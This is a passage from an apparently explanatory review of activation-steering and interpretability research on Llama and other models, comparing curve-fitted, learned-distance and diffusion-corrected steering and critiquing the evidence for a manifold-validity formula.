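The correlations for letters and ages are the highest but the least informative, because the researchers drew both curves through the averages in the known order. The distance between two answers along either curve therefore depends mostly on the number of steps between them. Even randomly scattered averages would give a correlation close to 1 if the steps were of similar length. Weekdays and months are better evidence because the order of their averages came from the states themselves.

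### Moving along the curve

For each pair of answers, Wurgaft and colleagues tested 50 points along the curve and 50 along a straight line. They inserted each point into the model's run on 16 questions and averaged the resulting probabilities. The most likely answer moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday along the curve. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle an unrelated token was sometimes more likely than any day.

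To measure how natural the outputs were, they compared the probabilities p at each point with the closest point q on the output curve, using

−log Σᵢ √(pᵢ qᵢ),

and added up the 50 results. The measure is zero if p and q are identical. An output split evenly between Monday and Thursday would score about 0.35, if the natural outputs put almost all their probability on one day or on two neighbours.

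They also ran the experiment in reverse, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for states that would produce those outputs. The search started from a straight line, and an R² value measures how closely the resulting path follows the fitted curve.

| Task | Score along the curve | Score along the straight line | R² of the path found by the search | R² of the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
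| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The curve's outputs were on average 2.8 times closer to natural ones. For weekdays, though, the straight line's total over 50 points was 0.93. Three evenly split points would be enough to produce that total, so most of the line may give fairly ordinary outputs.

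The days also appear in order partly because of how the curve was built. It passes through the average state for Tuesday, for example, and a model given that state so close to the output will usually answer "Tuesday". Straight segments from each average to the next would pass through the same averages in the same order. Comparing the curve with that path would show whether the curve's shape between the averages matters.

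The reverse experiment is more surprising, because its search used only the outputs and still moved towards the natural states. Earlier cases showed that training on the output alone can lead to dormant pathways. However, this search could change activations only along the 32 main directions of natural variation, which leave out most of the directions that a dormant pathway might use. For every task except weekdays, the researchers also penalised states of unusual length, to keep the search out of what they call a "high-norm shortcut basin". The natural path therefore depended partly on the choice of directions and the penalty, not only on the outputs.

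In one of two further experiments, Llama read long sequences of arbitrary nouns generated by a random walk over a hidden 5 × 5 grid. The researchers fitted a curved surface to Llama's states, and moving along one dimension of that surface changed the row but barely affected the column. This makes it less likely that the method works only for sequences the model saw in training, such as the days of the week.

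The other experiment used a small video model that predicts the next frame of Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car has to climb out of a valley. Distances along the curve correlated at 0.99 with distances between "outputs", compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. But these outputs are probabilities that the researchers calculated from the distance between a state and the average state for each position of the car. The correlation therefore compares the states with a function of the same states, and is weak evidence about the model's behaviour. The decoded frames are better evidence, because they showed the car blurred or in an ambiguous position on the straight path, but moving smoothly up the hill on the curve.

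### The shape of the path or the size of the replacement

The two kinds of steering in Llama also differed in how much of the model's state they replaced. Steering along the curve changed only the 64 main directions and kept the rest of the question's state, while straight steering replaced all 4,096 numbers with a blend of two averages. Straight steering may have done worse because it discarded information about the question, regardless of the shape of its path.

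Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, ran both paths in the same 64 directions, using the instruction-tuned version of the model. They also tested their own method, which doesn't need labelled averages to fit its geometry. They trained a small network, the encoder, to give each state a code, so that the distance between two codes matched the distance between the model's outputs. They then searched for the shortest path between two states under this distance, where a movement adds more length the more it changes the output. They trained the encoder together with a decoder, which reconstructs a state from its code, and left Llama's weights frozen.

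The table shows their naturalness scores, where lower is better. These scores are probably averages over the path rather than sums, so they aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

| Path | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 64 directions | 0.1014 | 0.1116 | 0.0261 | 0.1882 |
| Fitted curve, 64 directions | 0.1011 | 0.1152 | 0.0232 | 0.2076 |
| Learned distance, all 4,096 numbers | 0.0085 | 0.0456 | 0.0352 | 0.5308 |

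When both paths were restricted to the same 64 directions, the curve's advantage almost disappeared. This doesn't show that the shape of the path is irrelevant, because on some tasks neither path steered the model well. On the weekday task, the most likely token was a weekday at only 4 to 5% of the points, and the final point gave the target day a probability of 0.049. Oozeer and colleagues attribute this to the restriction to 64 directions. That can't be the whole explanation, since Wurgaft and colleagues also edited 64 directions and moved the answer from day to day.

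The learned distance did much better on weekdays and months, and worse on letters and ages. It also had a stronger effect on the model on every task. The probability of the target at the end of the path was 0.202 on weekdays and 0.785 on ages, compared with 0.049 and 0.138 for the other two paths. But all the paths for a given pair end at the average state for the target, so this difference must come from replacing the whole state at the end, not from the route. A straight line through all 4,096 numbers would separate the two effects, and Oozeer and colleagues list that control as future work.

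For the weekday data, the researchers checked whether the encoder had learned the right measure. They differentiated through the last layers of Llama to calculate the exact effect of each small movement on the output. The shortest paths under the exact and learned measures differed by only 0.2% of the distance between their endpoints. This suggests that the encoder learned the right measure, although the paths would also agree if both stayed close to the straight line. The researchers did not run this check for letters and ages, where they suspect the learned geometry no longer matches the model's.

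An output-based distance also ignores movements that don't affect the output, so a path can be short while passing through states that no input produces. DAS shares this weakness, but a curve fitted to states does not.

### A diffusion model of activations

Researchers can train a general model of natural activations instead of fitting a curve for every concept. Unlike the CL loss, such a model needs no labelled states, and researchers can apply it after any edit.

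Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, did this with diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. They collected a billion activations from a middle layer of Llama while it read web pages, and rescaled each coordinate to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In each training step, they took a natural activation z₀, random noise ε of the same size, and a random number t between 0 and 1, and mixed them:

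z_t = (1 − t) z₀ + t ε

A separate network takes z_t and t as input and is trained with a squared-error loss to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the activation to the noise. To generate a new activation, one starts with pure noise at t = 1 and takes small steps opposite to the predicted direction until t = 0.

To correct a steered state, Luo and colleagues substitute it for z₀, add noise up to t = 0.5, and remove the noise in 20 small steps. The noise is necessary because the network was trained only on noisy natural activations. Suppose a coordinate is always −1 or 1 in natural states, and steering has pushed it to 3. At t = 0.2, a natural 1 would become 0.8 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The steered value becomes 2.4 plus the same noise, which is eight standard deviations too high. At t = 0.5 it is only two standard deviations too high, so it is closer to the inputs the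 network was trained on.

More noise also erases more of the edit. In this example, a perfectly trained network returns the value to 1 if the noisy value is positive and to −1 if it is negative. If the steered value is x, the chance of ending at 1 is Φ((1 − t)x/t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Value before correction | Ends at 1 with t = 0.5 | Ends at 1 with t = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
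| 0.5 | 69% | 55% |
| 1 | 84% | 60% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 77% |

If the original value was −1, a weak edit to 0.5 is undone 31% of the time at t = 0.5. Even a natural value of 1 changes sign 16% of the time. A concept in a real model usually affects many coordinates, so noise is less likely to erase it. Luo and colleagues still acknowledge that the method loses information. When they noised and denoised unedited activations in Llama 8B, the model's loss rose by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder.

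The generated activations were close to natural ones but distinguishable from them. Luo and colleagues measured the difference with the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two samples. For Llama 8B, the distance from natural activations was 5.93 for generated activations and 6.91 for the autoencoder's reconstructions, compared with 2.60 between two samples of natural activations. The Fréchet distance doesn't capture other kinds of differences. The diffusion model also treats each token separately, so it can't detect a combination of states that is unusual across positions.

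### Fluency and strength

Strong steering often makes a model repeat itself or write nonsense. Luo and colleagues tested the correction on steering with SAE features, sentiment vectors and vectors for personality traits. Language models or other automated measures scored how well each text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. In all three settings, corrected steering expressed the concept more strongly at the same level of fluency. The correction worked better with larger diffusion models trained with more compute, and it helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as a typical activation.

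The correction also allowed larger multipliers without making the text less fluent. For an "evil" persona, text was as fluent at a multiplier of 3.0 with the correction as at 2.0 without it. For positive sentiment, the equivalent multipliers were 1.6 and 1.2. These numbers alone are weak evidence, because a correction that undid a third of the edit would also allow a larger multiplier. The corrected runs also had better concept scores at equal fluency, however, which rules out that explanation. Both "evil" texts were still poor, scoring 34 out of 100 for fluency.

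Luo and colleagues infer that some SAE features had steered badly because their directions pushed the state off the manifold. This is plausible, but the correction does more than remove an unnatural component. The diffusion model also fills in whatever the noise has hidden, using what it learned from web text, and the added details may help to express the concept. The effect on the output therefore depends on the diffusion model as well as the feature's direction.

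### Does validity decay with distance?

These methods rest on the idea that later layers work less well on states far from natural ones. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, turned that idea into a formula for what happens as the steering strength m increases. They make two assumptions:

- Natural activations lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold.
- A state has a "validity" between 0 and 1, which never increases with distance from the manifold. Average validity falls as an edit gets stronger, and this fall causes most of the damage to the model's abilities.

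For positive m, they write the average validity as

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)²/L₊)^(−p₊),

where m₊ is the strength at which the steered state meets the manifold, and L₊ and p₊ set how quickly validity falls. Negative m has its own three parameters.

They test the formula on pairs of answers to the same question, one expressing the target concept and the other its opposite. "Preference" is the log-odds of the first answer over the second. "Utility" is the log-odds that the model gives one of the two answers rather than any other. If the answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, preference is log 3 ≈ 1.10 and utility is log(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.41. The formula for preference is (αm + β)D(m) + b, while in the formula for utility, m appears only in D(m).

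The curves fitted well for steering vectors and for two kinds of weight edit in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, with R² mostly above 0.95. Preference first rose in proportion to m and then levelled off, while utility peaked near m = 0 and declined on both sides.

But Xu and colleagues inferred m₊ and the other parameters from the same output curves that the formula is supposed to explain. They did not fit a manifold or measure any state's distance from one. The preference curve also has nine adjustable parameters. A good fit shows that the formula describes the shape of the response, but a different mechanism could produce the same shape.

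Length normalisation is one such mechanism. Suppose a state h has length s, and v is a perpendicular steering vector of length 1. The length of h + mv is √(s² + m²). Transformers normalise the residual stream before each later layer reads it, so the original state shrinks to a fraction

s/√(s² + m²) = (1 + m²/s²)^(−1/2)

of its normal size. This is exactly Xu and colleagues' formula with m₊ = 0, L₊ = s² and p₊ = ½. The steering term, m times this fraction, first grows in proportion to m and then levels off at s, as preference did. A long vector can therefore crowd out the rest of the state in just this way, even if natural states don't lie on a thin manifold at all.

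Their measure of utility counts every answer outside the pair as a failure, so utility falls even if steering makes the model write a different but good restaurant review. The formula also allows validity to be higher after an edit than before, because the peak is at m₊ and not at zero. Utility sometimes rose slightly under weak steering, and Xu and colleagues suggest that the unedited state may not lie exactly on the manifold. If so, their manifold is not simply the set of natural states. They concede that the manifold assumption may fail for very large or diverse models.

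They also propose a training objective for interventions, called SPLIT:

L = λ_p L_p + λ_n L_n + γ · max(0, θ − (L_n − L_p))

L_p and L_n are the losses on the two answers. The first two terms keep both answers likely, and the last rewards preference for the target concept only until it reaches θ. On open-ended questions, steering vectors trained this way in Gemma scored 1.65 out of 2 on a combined measure of concept, instruction-following and fluency, compared with 1.56 for the next best method. For direct weight edits in Gemma, SPLIT scored slightly lower than an existing method. The loss doesn't include distance from natural states, so a better score doesn't show that the edited states are more natural.

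### Natural outputs and true explanations

Fluent and orderly outputs are most of what someone wants when controlling a model, but they are weaker evidence for an explanation. In the toy network with a dormant pathway, patching the misleading direction gave an output of 5, the same output that a real input of 5 gives, so the patch would get a perfect score on a measure of how natural outputs are.

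An edit that does nothing can also score well on such a measure. Oozeer and colleagues point out that a path which barely steers stays close to its starting output, and this may explain some of the baselines' better scores on letters and ages. Naturalness scores therefore need to be reported with a measure of whether the edit worked. Even then, they can be hard to interpret. On ages, the fitted curve made 95% of the intermediate ages the model's top answer at some point, but its naturalness score was slightly worse than the straight line's.

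The standard of comparison is partly a hypothesis. The output curve runs from Tuesday to Wednesday, so an even split between those two days counts as natural, while an even split between Monday and Thursday does not. That may be right, since the model usually gives some probability to neighbouring days. But the curve has data only at the averages, and if it joined the days in the wrong order, the measure would count the wrong mixtures as natural. The curve through the states also has data only at the averages. A point halfway between the averages for two days is "on the manifold" because the spline passes through it, whether or not any question produces a state like it.

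The averages can also mislead. When Wurgaft and colleagues grouped weekday states in a 70-billion-parameter Llama by the number of days added, they found circles arranged in a rough cylinder. Averaging each weekday's states over all the numbers of days added could give a point between these circles.

They suggest that curves fitted to natural activations could help with the problem Sutter and colleagues raised, that an unrestricted map can align any algorithm with a network. A curve fitted without reference to the outputs has less freedom to act as a lookup table. But their experiments edit the answer after the model has computed it, and they acknowledge that they haven't manipulated an intermediate variable. A stronger test would edit the starting day at an earlier layer and vary the number of days added, as the move-swap test varied the next move. If the edit turns Monday into Tuesday,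 the answer should become Thursday when the question adds two days and Friday when it adds three.

Pulling a state back towards natural ones can also prevent the experiment from answering its question. Suppose two features are always equal, so the only natural states are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and a researcher edits (1, 1) to (0, 1) to learn what the network does with the first feature alone. A perfect model of natural activations would move the edited state to (0, 0) or (1, 1), with equal odds. Moving it to (0, 0) changes the second feature too, while moving it to (1, 1) undoes the edit. If the edit's effect disappears after this correction, the researcher can't tell whether the effect depended on an unnatural pathway or whether the correction removed the change that caused it. Measuring how much of the intended change remains in the corrected state would at least show whether the correction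 removed it.
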